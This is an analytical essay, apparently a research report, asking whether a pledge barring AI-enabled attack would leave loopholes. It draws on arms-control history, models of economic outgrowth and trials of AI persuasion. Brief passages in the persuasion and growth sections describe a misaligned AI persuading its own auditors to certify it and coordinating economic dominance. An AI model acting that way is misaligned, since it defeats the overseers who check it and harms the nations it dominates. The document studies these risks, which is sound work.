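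Breaches were relatively minor. In January 1965, a Soviet nuclear explosion meant to dig a reservoir released debris that reached Japan, and some American tests also leaked. Governments complained, but no party resumed testing in the air.

### SALT I and the warheads it left out

In the *Interim Agreement* (1972), usually called SALT I, the United States and the Soviet Union froze the number of launchers for long-range nuclear missiles. They promised not to start building more fixed launchers on land, and they limited launchers on submarines. According to the Arms Control Association's *Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I)*, the United States kept 1,054 land-based silos and the Soviet Union 1,618, and the agreement did not limit bombers or the number of warheads. Article IV expressly permitted both sides to modernize and replace their missiles.

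The United States had already begun testing a substitute in 1968, the multiple independently targetable reentry vehicle (MIRV). A MIRV is one of several warheads on a single missile, each aimed at a different target. *Diverting the Arms Race into the Permitted Channels* (Kieninger 2016) takes its title from Gerard Smith, the chief American negotiator, who warned in 1969 that leaving some weapons unrestricted diverts the race into them and that "you might fool yourself that you have accomplished something."

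President Nixon and Henry Kissinger, his national security adviser, left the gap open because they expected to win there. Kissinger told senators that the agreement confined competition to technology, where the United States had a significant advantage. They underestimated how quickly the Soviet Union would develop its own MIRVs, which it began deploying in 1974. It then added about 500 warheads a year to its land-based missiles. The Pentagon estimated that American warheads rose from 5,700 in mid-1972 to 9,000 in early 1981, and Soviet warheads from 2,500 to 7,000. Norris and Cochran (1997), in *US - USSR/Russian Strategic Offensive Nuclear Forces*, consider the Pentagon's published figures too low for both sides.

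MIRVs were also more dangerous than the launchers they replaced, because they gave an advantage to whoever struck first. Suppose each side has 1,000 missiles in silos and needs two warheads to be confident of destroying one silo. If every missile has one warhead, an attacker that fires everything can be confident of destroying at most 500 silos and has no missiles left. If every missile has ten, the attacker can aim two warheads at each of the 1,000 silos with 200 missiles and keep 800. In reality, submarines would have survived such an attack, which made it much less tempting. Kissinger himself wrote in *A New Approach to Arms Control* (Time, 1983) that multiple warheads were making the SALT approach obsolete.

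Some Soviet conduct fell between substitution and breach. The agreement barred converting launchers for light missiles into launchers for heavy ones, but the Soviet negotiators refused to define "heavy". The American delegation stated its own definition, which covered any missile significantly larger than the largest existing light one. The Soviet Union then replaced many light missiles with the SS-19, which was much larger and carried up to six warheads. This ignored the American definition, which Moscow had never accepted, but it did not violate the text. In its review of the next treaty, the Senate Intelligence Committee valued the joint commission that the two countries used to settle disputes, but expected Moscow to exploit every ambiguity to the full. *Analysis and Compliance Enforcement in SALT Verification*, a paper released by the CIA, goes further and alleges extensive camouflage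 and questionable compliance.

Limits on missiles with multiple independently targeted warheads (MIRVs) came slowly. In 1974 the American and Soviet leaders agreed in outline to cap these missiles at 1,320 on each side, according to the Atomic Archive's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty II Treaty (1979)*. By then the American MIRV program was far along, and the Senate never approved the resulting treaty. The first treaty that cut the number of long-range warheads came in 1991.

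It is harder to say how much worse the agreement made things. Kieninger argues that it spurred the arms race, but both countries would probably have deployed MIRVs without it, perhaps on more missiles. The number of American land-based launchers had stopped increasing in 1968, so the freeze mainly held back the Soviet Union. The United States answered the Soviet buildup with a massive one of its own, but Podvig (2008), in *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't*, finds that the Soviet missiles never gave Moscow the ability to disarm its rival. The agreement may have curbed one part of the growth in arsenals, though not the growth as a whole.

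### A ban on any chemical used as a weapon

The 1993 Chemical Weapons Convention defines chemical weapons by their effects and intended use rather than by a list, so a chemist can't get around it by inventing a new one. It defines a toxic chemical as any chemical that can kill, incapacitate or permanently harm people or animals through its action on living processes. Such a chemical counts as a weapon unless its holder intends it for a permitted purpose and the type and quantity fit that purpose. The permitted purposes are industry, medicine and other peaceful uses; protection against chemical weapons; military uses that don't depend on toxicity; and law enforcement.

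The AI in Yudkowsky's story got around a schedule of prohibited drugs by researching a new one, but the convention's definition would cover an equivalent new poison from the day someone made it as a weapon. The convention's schedules of chemicals determine what governments must declare and what inspectors visit, but they don't limit the ban. The quantity test also gives inspectors something to measure. A laboratory may hold a few grams of a nerve agent to test protective equipment, but it could not explain several tons that way.

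The novichok nerve agents tested this design. Soviet chemists developed them in secret and, according to Vil Mirzayanov, a chemist who exposed the program, chose some of the ingredients to pass as ordinary industrial or agricultural chemicals. In 2018 attackers used a novichok against Sergei Skripal, a former Russian intelligence officer, in Salisbury, England. The agent was not on the schedules, but using it as a weapon was clearly illegal. The parties added novichoks to the schedules in 2019. When the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny was poisoned in 2020, international inspectors found a related agent that the new entries did not list. The schedules missed the agent both times, as Yudkowsky expects patches to do, but the definition covered it. Russia denies responsibility for both attacks.

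Defining chemical weapons by purpose did not stop Syria from using them. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013 and gave up about 1,300 tons of declared chemicals, but investigators later concluded that its air force had dropped chlorine on several towns. The convention's schedules do not list chlorine, because water treatment plants need it, so it was an easy substitute for the surrendered stockpile. A ban on listed agents might have allowed the attacks, but the convention's broader definition let investigators identify them as a breach. Russia vetoed the renewal of the body that assigned blame, and the other parties eventually suspended Syria's voting rights.

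The remaining room for substitution is in the purposes the Chemical Weapons Convention permits, such as law enforcement. In 2002 Russian forces ended a hostage siege in a Moscow theater by pumping in an anesthetic gas, which killed more than 120 of the hostages, and they treated this as law enforcement. It took the parties until 2021 to decide that spraying such drugs does not count as law enforcement.

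The Chemical Weapons Convention has done better overall than the other agreements. Its 193 parties had destroyed all of their declared chemical weapons, more than 70,000 tons, by 2023. The Biological Weapons Convention also defines weapons by purpose but has no inspectors, and the Soviet Union violated it with an enormous secret program. A definition by purpose therefore needs inspection at least as much as a list of banned items does.

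The chemical ban also had an advantage that a ban on AI-driven domination would lack. Major powers could give up gas without losing much military strength because they had other weapons that worked better. The convention stops states from replacing one chemical weapon with another but leaves every other way of killing alone. In that sense it is also a narrow prohibition, and states may have accepted it partly because they had so many substitutes.

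A comparable AI clause might bar a rival's AI from acquiring a neighbor's infrastructure except for ordinary commercial purposes and on a scale that fits them. Inspectors can measure scale, for example as a share of the power grid. Purpose would be much harder to establish, since a company seeking profit and a government seeking leverage may buy the same grid.

### When a poorer substitute is still a gain

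Arms-control scholars don't usually expect a treaty to change what a rival wants. In *Strategy and Arms Control* (1961), Thomas Schelling and Morton Halperin wrote that arms control should aim to make war less likely, make it less destructive if it comes, and reduce the cost of preparing for it. By that standard, a treaty can be worthwhile even if both sides immediately look for substitutes, provided the substitutes are slower, costlier or less dangerous than what it banned. In the terms of the formal models, the ban has to lower V(F), the value of the rival's best remaining plan, or at least reduce the harm done in pursuing it.

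The example of cruisers mostly supports this reply, because they were cheaper and weaker than battleships. Underground nuclear tests support it on fallout but not on warhead development. Germany's pocket battleships were much weaker than the fleet it would have wanted, but this benefit lasted only while other governments were willing to defend the treaty.

SALT I is the clearest failure. It left MIRVs unconstrained, and they were neither slower nor costlier than the means it barred. Melvin Laird, Nixon's defense secretary, later called them "relatively low-cost" in an essay quoted by the blog Arms Control Wonk (2016). They also made a first strike more attractive. William Hyland, who worked on Kissinger's staff, called the decision not to constrain them "truly fateful" and harmful to American security, in a passage quoted by Arms Control Wonk (2009). *Special SALT Briefing Notes* (1972),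 from Kissinger's office, prepared officials for the charge that the agreements did nothing to reduce the offensive threat in the years ahead.

Before the signing, the United States already had a cheap substitute and had resisted banning it. Negotiators of a no-attack pledge could look for the same warning sign by asking which permitted activities the rival is already expanding and refuses to discuss. This won't reveal options that nobody has thought of yet, such as long-range rockets in 1919.

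| Treaty | Means barred or capped | Substitution | Cheating or exit | Fate of the purpose |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Versailles, 1919 | Large warships, heavy guns, tanks, submarines | Pocket battleships, rockets, submarines designed abroad | False tonnages, secret training, open rearmament in 1935 | Failed, mainly through breaches that nobody punished |
| Washington, 1922 | Battleship size and total tonnage | Large cruisers, then cruisers with many 6-inch guns | Some false tonnages; Japan left after giving notice | Battleship race halted for about 14 years |
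| Partial Test Ban, 1963 | Tests in air, space and water | Well over a thousand underground tests | Some leaks of debris across borders | Fallout fell sharply; weapons development continued |
| SALT I, 1972 | New missile launchers | Several warheads per missile | Disputed claims of concealment | Launchers frozen; warheads multiplied |
| Chemical Weapons Convention, 1993 | Any toxic chemical intended as a weapon | Narrow, mainly under the law enforcement exception | Attacks in Syria; novichok poisonings | Declared stocks destroyed; some use continued |

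These cases are poor evidence of how often states substitute one means for another, because historians remember treaties with famous loopholes better than treaties that worked. Nor can anyone know what the United States and the Soviet Union would have done in the 1970s without SALT I.

The comparison with AI is even weaker on speed. Diplomats took eight years to cap the cruisers and nearly two decades to reduce the warheads, but new classes of ship and missile also took years to build, so they had some time to respond. An AI that could find and carry out a substitute in months would leave them much less time. Officials also knew about most of the substitutes in the table when they signed. A more capable AI would be more likely to find plans like the V-2, which none of the negotiators had considered.

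Almost all these substitutes were other weapons, whereas the worry about the no-attack pledge is that the rival will turn to growth, influence or infrastructure. The interwar record offers indirect evidence on this. When Germany and Japan set out to dominate their neighbors, they went back to armies and battleships rather than settle for what the treaties allowed, which suggests that peaceful means looked much worse to them than conquest. Whether peaceful means would look as poor to a state with a very capable AI depends first on how much it could achieve through economic growth alone.

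## Models of dominance through economic growth

A country that became rich enough might dominate its neighbors without threatening them. In *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), Forethought researcher Tom Davidson considers whether the country that leads in AI could come to produce nearly all of the world's output without acting aggressively or breaking any international norm. He labels the piece speculative and treats its conclusions as tentative. If such a route exists, the no-attack pledge would not block it, because the pledge doesn't limit how fast either economy may grow.

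### Growth that speeds up with size

In recent history, economies have grown roughly exponentially, doubling their output about every 30 years. Two economies that grow exponentially at the same rate keep the same relative size, so if American output is eight times British output today, it would still be eight times as large in a century.

Davidson thinks artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which he means AI that automates both cognitive work and physical labor, would probably end this pattern. A country today can't easily turn extra output into extra workers, but with AGI it could spend that output on chips and robots, which would produce still more output to spend. This feedback loop, together with those that economies already have, would make the growth rate rise as the economy expands.

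He illustrates this with an equation in which an economy's growth rate is proportional to its size:

Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)

Y₀ is initial output, t is the number of years, and k sets how strongly size raises growth. The growth rate at any moment is k times current output. For illustration, suppose k is 0.0005 and two economies, neither representing a real country, start with outputs of 60 and 40, with no trade or copying between them.

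| Year | Larger economy | Its growth rate | Smaller economy | Its growth rate | Larger economy's share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 60 | 3% | 40 | 2% | 60% |
| 25 | 240 | 12% | 80 | 4% | 75% |
| 32 | 1,500 | 75% | 111 | 5.6% | 93% |

The smaller economy grows faster every year but still falls further behind, because the same lag in years becomes a larger gap in output as growth accelerates. It reaches 60 after almost 17 years and stays 17 years behind from then on. Davidson makes the same point with a leader whose economy is 50% larger, which puts it 14 years ahead at 3% growth. If output eventually doubles every two years, 14 years is seven doublings, and the leader's economy is 128 times the size of the follower's.

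Davidson's equation can't hold indefinitely, since it makes the larger economy infinite shortly after year 33. It also assumes very favorable returns, with the yearly increase in output proportional to the square of output. If the increase were proportional to output itself, growth would be exponential and the shares would stay fixed. If it were proportional to the square root of output, growth would slow and the smaller economy would gain on the larger one. With the larger economy again starting at 3% growth, its share would fall from 60% to about 54% over a century.

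The Foundation for American Innovation's *The limits to explosive growth* describes a similar sensitivity in a standard model of economic growth. When one exponent in that model is slightly below 1, diminishing returns eventually set in and growth settles down, but when it is above 1, output heads toward infinity. For a lead to widen on its own, AI therefore has to overcome diminishing returns for long enough that size becomes an advantage, which takes more than making an economy more productive.

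### What the leader would have to give up

Trade weakens the basic argument, because countries that trade extensively grow more like a single economy. The United States produces about a quarter of world output. If other countries traded with one another but not with the United States, the equation implies that they would grow faster as a group. With the same k, the American share would shrink from 25% to 10% in 20 years. A country therefore needs more than half of world output before it can outgrow the rest of the world on its own.

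Davidson finds it plausible that AI could lift one country past that mark. Britain's share of world output rose from about 1% in 1500 to 8% in 1900. If the United States' output grew eightfold relative to everyone else's, its share would be about 72%, and the same growth would give China about two-thirds. The British example only weakly supports a peaceful route, because Britain's rise took four centuries and came with an empire won largely by force. A bloc would need a smaller jump, since the United States and its main allies already produce slightly more than half of world output.

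No country can make everything it needs. Semiconductor production depends on difficult steps done in several countries, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips. Davidson imagines a sudden break in trade that cuts every country's output to a third, in which case the leader would keep its share and continue to pull ahead. The leader could also withdraw from trade gradually, or use its ability to withdraw to negotiate better terms. His assumption that everyone suffers equally favors the leader, because a monopoly supplier could refuse the leader's offers and wait for another buyer.

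The equation gives some idea of how much going it alone slows growth. If the economies of 60 and 40 traded so freely that they grew as one economy of 100 and kept their shares, the larger would reach 240 in year 15. Alone, it would get there in year 25. Davidson replies that a government may accept a temporary loss for permanent dominance, especially if growth is so fast that the loss lasts only weeks. A government that wants prosperity would have little reason to accept that loss, so growing alone mostly suits a rival that values supremacy for its own sake.

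Davidson is most troubled by the objection that other countries could copy the leader's technology. A country at the technological frontier has to make its own discoveries, while others can learn by buying its products and taking them apart. Japan and China grew much faster than the United States this way during the twentieth century. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 drew on American training techniques, and Davidson thinks the mere announcement of OpenAI's o1 model made similar systems much easier to build.

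He also gives an economic reason to expect copying after AGI. AI that supplies cognitive labor is most valuable when combined with factories, raw materials and physical labor, and no single country has most of these. American AI companies would therefore compete to instruct German workers in German factories, and the first generation of advanced robots would be spread around the world. Washington could forbid such sales, but its own companies would lose revenue and perhaps customers to Chinese competitors. The buyer's country also learns more from each sale than the buyer pays for, so private firms will sell more technology than a government seeking dominance would want.

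A small amount of copying makes a large difference in the equation. In Gan's model, which tracks AI capability instead of output, the follower closes about a tenth of its gap with the leader each month through diffusion. Diffusion supplies 81% of the follower's progress at the start. If the smaller economy in the example above closes only a tenth of the gap each year, its output reaches about 218 in year 25 and 1,170 in year 32. The larger economy's share is then 52% in year 25 and 56% in year 32, compared with 75% and 93% without copying.

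Countries don't automatically copy the leader's technology, however. Income per person in Mali was about a fifth of Britain's in 1800 and is about a twenty-fifth today, according to *The staggering welfare consequences of catch-up growth*. A laggard with strong industry and schools can probably follow the leader at some distance, but a poor neighbor may fall much further behind even if nobody tries to keep technology from it.

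Davidson also considers whether fear of setting a precedent would keep a bloc from forming. If 100 people had equal shares of the economy, 51 of them could band together and outgrow the other 49. Then 26 of the 51 could do the same to the remaining 25, and so on. People who foresaw this might refuse to form the first bloc. Davidson doubts this fear would stop a bloc united by an ideology, or a single country whose government can prevent half of its economy from breaking away.

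He tentatively concludes that the leading country could outgrow the rest only through a large, well-coordinated effort to stop its technology from spreading. He thinks the United States and its allies are the most likely to try, by extending their existing export controls on AI chips to outgrow authoritarian countries, and that a bloc led by China might try the same against them. A small group that had seized power in a coup could also try, using obedient AI systems to run the government and much of the economy.

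The White House Council of Economic Advisers' *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026) describes an American effort to establish global dominance through technology exports, which by Davidson's reasoning would help other countries catch up. It also describes Pax Silica, a partnership on AI supply chains whose members include Japan and Qatar. The partnership could become the sort of bloc Davidson has in mind, though so far its stated purpose is growth for its members.

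### Whether copying would be fast enough

In a comment on the LessWrong copy of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?*, Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project and helped write the scenario *AI 2027*, argued that a leading country would not need much effort to keep rivals from copying its technology. Ordinary spying, leaks and reverse engineering happen at human speed, he argued. If one country's AI made progress 100 times faster than usual, rival engineers would still need months or years to dissect a product and build their own version, which would be obsolete by then. Secrets would also leak less, because no human employees would know them and no human spy could join a workforce of AI systems.

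Davidson answered that copying should speed up too. Products would spread faster, and a copier starts with clues the inventor didn't have. The two then found that Davidson had assumed the laggards had powerful AI of their own, perhaps six months behind, while Kokotajlo had assumed only the leader had superhuman AI. Kokotajlo agreed that copying might keep pace if everyone had it.

Davidson and Kokotajlo still disagreed about how much a six-month lead would matter. Davidson estimated that, during a very rapid burst of AI progress, it might be equivalent to having 1,000 times as many researchers, each much smarter and thinking four times as fast. He granted that a laggard might then be too slow. But he expected the burst to end, after which a country such as Germany would have AI about as good as the leader's, while the construction of new industry could continue for years. Kokotajlo expected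 the burst and the industrial buildup to overlap, so that by the time others caught up in AI, the leader would already have more than half of the industry that mattered for further growth. He thought that with such a lead, China, or perhaps even Israel, could outgrow the rest of the world if nobody attacked it or cut off its trade.

The worked example supports part of each view. When the smaller economy closes a tenth of the gap each year, it does well for a long time, but the leader's share begins to rise again near the end, when growth has become too fast for copying at a fixed pace to keep up. If copying sped up along with growth, the leader would gain much less.

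Kokotajlo's account also involves force. He writes that a small leader such as Israel would at some point have to turn its economic advantage into control of territory, or the rest of the world would catch up. The pledge would forbid its AI to help it gain that control. He mentions one alternative, expansion into space.

In Davidson's calculation, whether a single company could overtake the rest of the world depends on how fast its capital doubles. He considers an AI company that has a monopoly on frontier AI for nine more months and owns $1 trillion of factories and robots. The rest of the world has about $400 trillion of physical capital, so the company would have to double its capital every month for all nine months to overtake it. Davidson guessed that capital would take about a year to double just after AGI, so he thought the company would probably not succeed. He later raised his estimate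 of the company's chances because its AI would keep improving before the race to build capital began.

A company, unlike a country, can decide as a unit what to sell. A single AI system that ran most of a country's industry might be able to do the same. That would make the necessary coordination easier for an obedient AI working for a determined government, and easier still for a misaligned one that doesn't have to persuade exporters to forgo their profits.

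### Seizing unclaimed resources

Davidson's second route, which doesn't depend on accelerating growth, is for a country to take resources that nobody yet controls, such as those of the high seas and, above all, energy in space. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth. A country that captured the rest could in principle raise its output about a billionfold, if raw materials didn't run short first.

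It is unclear whether a country with 60% of world output could take much more than 60% of the resources in space. Other countries would see what was at stake and might launch their own missions. If each country took resources in proportion to its economy, the leader's share would stay at 60%. If the first to arrive could take nearly everything, a moderate lead on Earth would become an overwhelming one.

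Even dividing space resources in proportion to economic output could make a temporary lead permanent. Suppose a country produced 90% of world output because it was far ahead in technology. It would eventually reach the limits of technology, and other countries would catch up. But if it had claimed 90% of the solar system's resources in the meantime, they could match its technology and still be much poorer.

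Taking unclaimed energy attacks nobody, so the no-attack pledge would permit it. But it would strain Davidson's condition that the leader break no international norm. The 1967 Outer Space Treaty forbids states to appropriate any part of outer space, including the Moon and other celestial bodies. Governments disagree about whether a company may own what it extracts there, and the United States says it may. A leader's AI could exploit that disagreement like any other loophole. Physically keeping other countries' spacecraft away, though, would come much closer to an attack. The route probably satisfies the pledge only while others are unable or unwilling to compete for the same places.

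### How many economists expect such growth

Davidson acknowledges that most economists don't expect AGI to accelerate growth significantly. The most direct evidence is a survey, *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026), whose respondents included 69 leading economists and 52 AI industry and policy experts, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's summary. The median respondent in each group expected American output to grow by 2.5% a year, somewhat above the usual official forecasts. Most of the economists expected no major departure from recent trends, citing slow adoption, possible infrastructure shortages, an aging population, government policy and the record of earlier technologies.

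The survey also described a scenario of rapid progress in which, by 2030, AI surpasses humans at most cognitive and physical tasks and robots can work in any home or factory. In that scenario, the economists forecast growth of only 3.5% a year by 2050, and their forecasts varied much more. Karger and colleagues found that experts disagreed mainly about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and less about how soon it would arrive.

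In Asterisk's *The Great Inflection?*, a debate on explosive growth, the skeptics' main evidence is that American growth stayed near 2% a year through the spread of electricity, modern chemistry and computers. The other side replies that none of these technologies could substitute for human labor in general, and that standard growth models predict a large acceleration, at least for a while, from one that can.

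Many low forecasts concern a less capable kind of AI. The Council of Economic Advisers collected estimates that AI will raise output by 1% to more than 45%, but most assume that AI can only partly replace human labor. For AI that could do every human task, the Council cites the economist Robin Hanson's 2001 estimate of 45% growth per year, but it treats AGI as beyond the scope of its paper. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) assembles scenarios with a wider range. The lowest, based on the economist Daron Acemoglu's work, adds 0.12% a year to output. In others, growth reaches 18% or 30% a year.

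The table applies some of these figures to two economies that start with 60% and 40% of total output. A 2% rate represents growth without gains from AI. The economists' ordinary forecast of 2.5% allows for some progress in AI, so when the smaller economy grows at that rate, both economies benefit from AI, but only the larger one grows at the rate in the rapid scenario.

| Growth over 25 years | Larger economy's share at the end |
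| --- | --- |
| Both grow 2% a year | 60% |
| 2.12% against 2%, with Acemoglu's estimate as the difference | 61% |
| 3.5% against 2.5%, the economists' rapid and ordinary forecasts | 66% |
| Davidson's equation, with a tenth of the gap copied each year | 52% |
| Davidson's equation, without copying | 75% |
| 18% against 2% | 98% |

On the forecasts that most economists find believable, 25 years of growth barely changes the balance, so little would be lost if the pledge didn't cover it. The last row shows that a leader can become dominant without accelerating growth if it alone can grow very fast, but this again depends on keeping its technology from others. *Modeling AI-Driven Production and Competitiveness* (2025), which simulates the American and Chinese economies, suggests that the leader might also change. The United States kept a stable lead while AI served as a tool for human workers.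 When AI agents became producers themselves, output depended more on their number and capability, which gave China a way to catch up.

### Whether the laggards could notice and respond

Davidson sets aside the question of whether other countries would intervene militarily. An attempt to outgrow them would be hard to hide, because growth shows up in trade figures, electricity use and satellite images of new factories. A government would announce a ban on technology exports to the firms that had to obey it, but the ban's purpose would be less obvious, since the government could present it as a precaution against military use. If Yudkowsky is right, growth figures may give no warning of a misaligned AI. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* quotes his expectation that growth will stay at about 5% a year until AI suddenly kills everyone.

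In the worked example, the larger economy needs almost 17 years to go from 60% to two-thirds of total output, another eight to reach 75%, and seven more to reach 93%, which leaves the laggards plenty of time. If k is ten times as large, so that the larger economy starts out growing at 30% a year, the whole sequence takes just over three years, less time than treaty negotiations have often taken.

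The laggards' peaceful options are best early on. They can trade with each other, which works while they together produce more than half of world output. They can tax the leader's companies operating in their territory, as Davidson points out in his exchange with Kokotajlo. They can also withhold inputs. Clancy and Naugle (2026), in *AI Sovereignty*, list accelerator chips, electricity, water, data and skilled workers among the inputs a state can use to speed up its own AI development or slow a rival's. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a paper on supply-chain chokepoints, notes that a country with a near-monopoly on refining exercises its power through export licenses. Withholding inputs hurts the leader less once it has learned to do without the supplier, which very capable AI may help it do quickly.

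The laggard's remaining option is war. But because the pledge binds both states, a laggard that keeps it can't use its AI to sabotage the leader's factories or data centers while it still has a chance of success. Its soldiers could attack without AI, but at a growing disadvantage. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) notes that analysts since Thucydides have regarded uneven growth, and the shifts in power that follow, as a cause of war. A laggard that saw itself falling behind would therefore have more and more reason to abandon the pledge, while the leader would have more reason to insist on it.

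A larger economy does not by itself give one country control over another. The smaller economy in the example almost triples in 32 years, and its government can still pass its own laws. If the smaller country has nuclear weapons that would survive a first strike, it can also deter an invasion by a much richer country. To dominate the smaller country without attacking it, the richer one would have to persuade its voters and officials, or gain control of things it can't do without.

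## Evidence on persuasion and control of infrastructure

The no-attack pledge does not prohibit persuasion or control of infrastructure. The evidence on persuasion comes from controlled trials and from influence operations that AI companies have exposed. On infrastructure, the 2025 trade conflict between the United States and China is a well-documented case of each government using the other's dependence as leverage.

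### Trials against debaters and canvassers

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 online participants. In the first three, each participant rated a stance on British policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with either an AI model or a human persuader, and rated it again. The median conversation lasted 14 minutes, and nobody told participants whether their partner was an AI or a human. A control group chatted with an AI about something nonpolitical.

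The human persuaders were skilled or experienced, and they had good reasons to try hard. All 56 debaters had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the issues, spent about eight paid hours researching them and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The 87 laypeople were the best of 1,154 entrants in a tournament. The 19 canvassers worked for a British fundraising firm and had typically held about 10,000 such conversations in their careers.

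| Human persuaders | Effect on agreement, in points | AI's lead over them, in points |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Random laypeople | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best laypeople from the tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

For the last row, 43 debaters came back for eight hours with a tool that let them practice against the AI and see what it would have said at any point in their earlier conversations. They improved by about one point, which could be chance. (The lead in that row compares them only with the AI models in the same experiment.)

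The AI's advantage seems to come from volume. It answered almost instantly with 294 words on average, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers restricted the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. The unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, and the restricted one made about 12. Across all the groups, the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did, and participants mostly couldn't tell which claims were false. The models were commercial ones told to supply information, so a government could probably get similar results without building a special system.

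In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Eighteen canvassers from a firm that had raised money for this charity for seven years increased the average gift by about 7 pence, and the AI increased it by about 21 pence.

### From a changed opinion to a changed government

Most of these effects faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted the participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations about policy, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the humans' from 7.3 to a level too small to detect. The effect on donations had also disappeared after about four and a half months. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) reported that in an earlier British experiment, 36% to 42% of the effect of talking to OpenAI's GPT-4o remained after one month. A rival that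 wanted to sway an election would therefore have to reach voters shortly before it, or keep talking to them.

Reaching foreign voters is harder than reaching participants in the trials, whom the researchers paid about £12 an hour. A government that paid ten million voters at that rate for a 14-minute conversation would spend about £28 million. A state could easily afford that, but it could hardly make the payments in secret. Without payment, many people would not finish the conversation, and Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge that the trial conditions are hard to reproduce elsewhere.

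Even a lasting change of opinion may not change what people do. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had AI models ask 14,779 British adults to support real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and democratic reform. The conversations raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another. But the versions of the AI that changed opinions most did not win the most signatures. Opinions moved mainly among people who had not supported the petition, whereas the extra signatures came mainly from people who already did. A rival might therefore gain more by mobilizing its sympathizers than by converting opponents, and that could be enough to swing a close election, although signing a petition is much easier than changing one's vote.

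Participants in the trials also heard only one persuader, while voters in an election hear several, and the other parties can use AI too. If its favored candidate won, the rival would still need the new government to do what it wants, perhaps against the advice of that government's own officials and army. No trial has measured any of these later steps. A 13-point effect in a conversation could therefore have almost no effect on who governs, or it could decide a close election.

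A rival might gain more by trying to persuade a few officials than millions of voters. It matters less that persuasion fades when an official only has to sign one contract or approve one license, and an AI that already works for a ministry has the official's attention. The trials provide little evidence on this because their persuaders and participants were strangers discussing public policy. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues mention that a misaligned AI could try to influence the people assigned to audit it. Its first audience would be its own government, and persuading an inspector to certify it would not breach a rule against attack.

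### What exposed influence operations achieved

Outside the trials, most known operations that used AI have failed to find an audience. In October 2025 a ChatGPT user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked for help with a campaign to discredit Sanae Takaichi, who became Japan's prime minister. The model refused. According to OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026), the user returned at the end of the month and asked it to polish a status report, which showed that the campaign had gone ahead without ChatGPT. The user's documents described a wider program with at least hundreds of staff and thousands of fake accounts. The campaign's YouTube videos had single-digit views, its posts on X mostly drew no reaction, and its most popular meme on the art site Pixiv reached 108 views. The user reported that the platforms had removed almost 200 of the campaign's accounts within days.

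OpenAI's investigators compared posts that a Russia-linked operator had generated in the same batch. Some received tens of thousands of views and others almost none, depending mainly on how popular the posting account was. Ben Nimmo, an investigator at OpenAI, had already said in GBH's *OpenAI takes down covert operations tied to China and other countries* (2025) that using AI did not generally get such operations more engagement, so a lack of content was apparently not what limited them.

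AI lets smaller teams attempt more. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes an Istanbul company that used Claude to build and sell a platform for manipulating Malaysian elections. The platform ran about a thousand fake accounts on X and profiled voters in all 222 parliamentary constituencies from census and electoral data. Anthropic found no evidence that the material had reached authentic communities, so it placed the operation in the second of six categories on the Breakout Scale, which rates how far an operation has spread. Propaganda work by three Iranian state bodies reached the third category because channels sympathetic to Iran's Revolutionary Guards shared it.

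A former editor-in-chief of Sputnik Moldova used Claude to turn local news into Russian-language articles, which appeared in Russian state outlets that already had an audience. The articles then spread across other sites, so one claim seemed to have several independent sources. An employee of another state outlet used Claude to write captions and scripts, some of which went on air. Anthropic could not determine how much of the outlets' output came from Claude. The one Telegram post it matched exactly to Claude's output had about 2,000 views.

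This record probably understates what covert persuasion can do. AI companies mostly see operations that use their own models, and the Chinese program also ran DeepSeek and Qwen, two Chinese models, on its own computers. An operation that nobody detected would not appear in these reports. OpenAI argues in *AI and the Future of Democratic Defense* that view counts may also miss part of an operation's purpose. A government may care more about silencing a few critics than convincing many strangers. The Chinese user claimed that operators had provoked a dissident into arguments on X and then filed thousands of complaints about the replies to get the account restricted. OpenAI could not confirm the complaints but found that X had restricted the account.

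### Networks with a hub

Farrell and Newman (2019), in *Weaponized Interdependence*, explain how ordinary economic ties can give one state power over another. Many networks grow unevenly, so a few hubs end up with most of the connections. A state that controls a hub can watch what others send through it (the "panopticon effect") or deny them access (the "chokepoint effect"). Farrell and Newman tested the idea on the internet and on SWIFT, the messaging system banks use for international payments.

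Farrell and Newman add that a state can exploit a hub on its territory only if it has effective legal authority over the hub, and domestic institutions and norms that allow it to use that authority for strategic ends. A capable AI could search trade records for small suppliers that many industries depend on without knowing it, though it would not change where the hubs are. The target could use its own AI to run the same search and buy from elsewhere before anyone exploited the dependence.

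Drezner (2020), in *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence*, describes the result as a bargaining advantage. That is much less than dominance, and the advantage's value depends on what the other side will give up to restore the supply.

### The rare-earth controls of 2025

Rare earths are metals used in the strong magnets inside electric cars, smartphones and missiles. According to *Divide and Rule* (Evenett, 2026), a study of Chinese export data, China does about 70% of the mining, 90% of the processing and 93% of the magnet manufacturing.

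| Date | What happened |
| --- | --- |
| December 2024 | China bans exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States after Washington tightens its controls on chip technology |
| April 2025 | China requires export licenses for seven rare earths after new American tariffs |
| October 9, 2025 | China extends the licenses to magnets made abroad, from December 1, if Chinese heavy rare earths are at least 0.1% of their value or their makers used Chinese technology |
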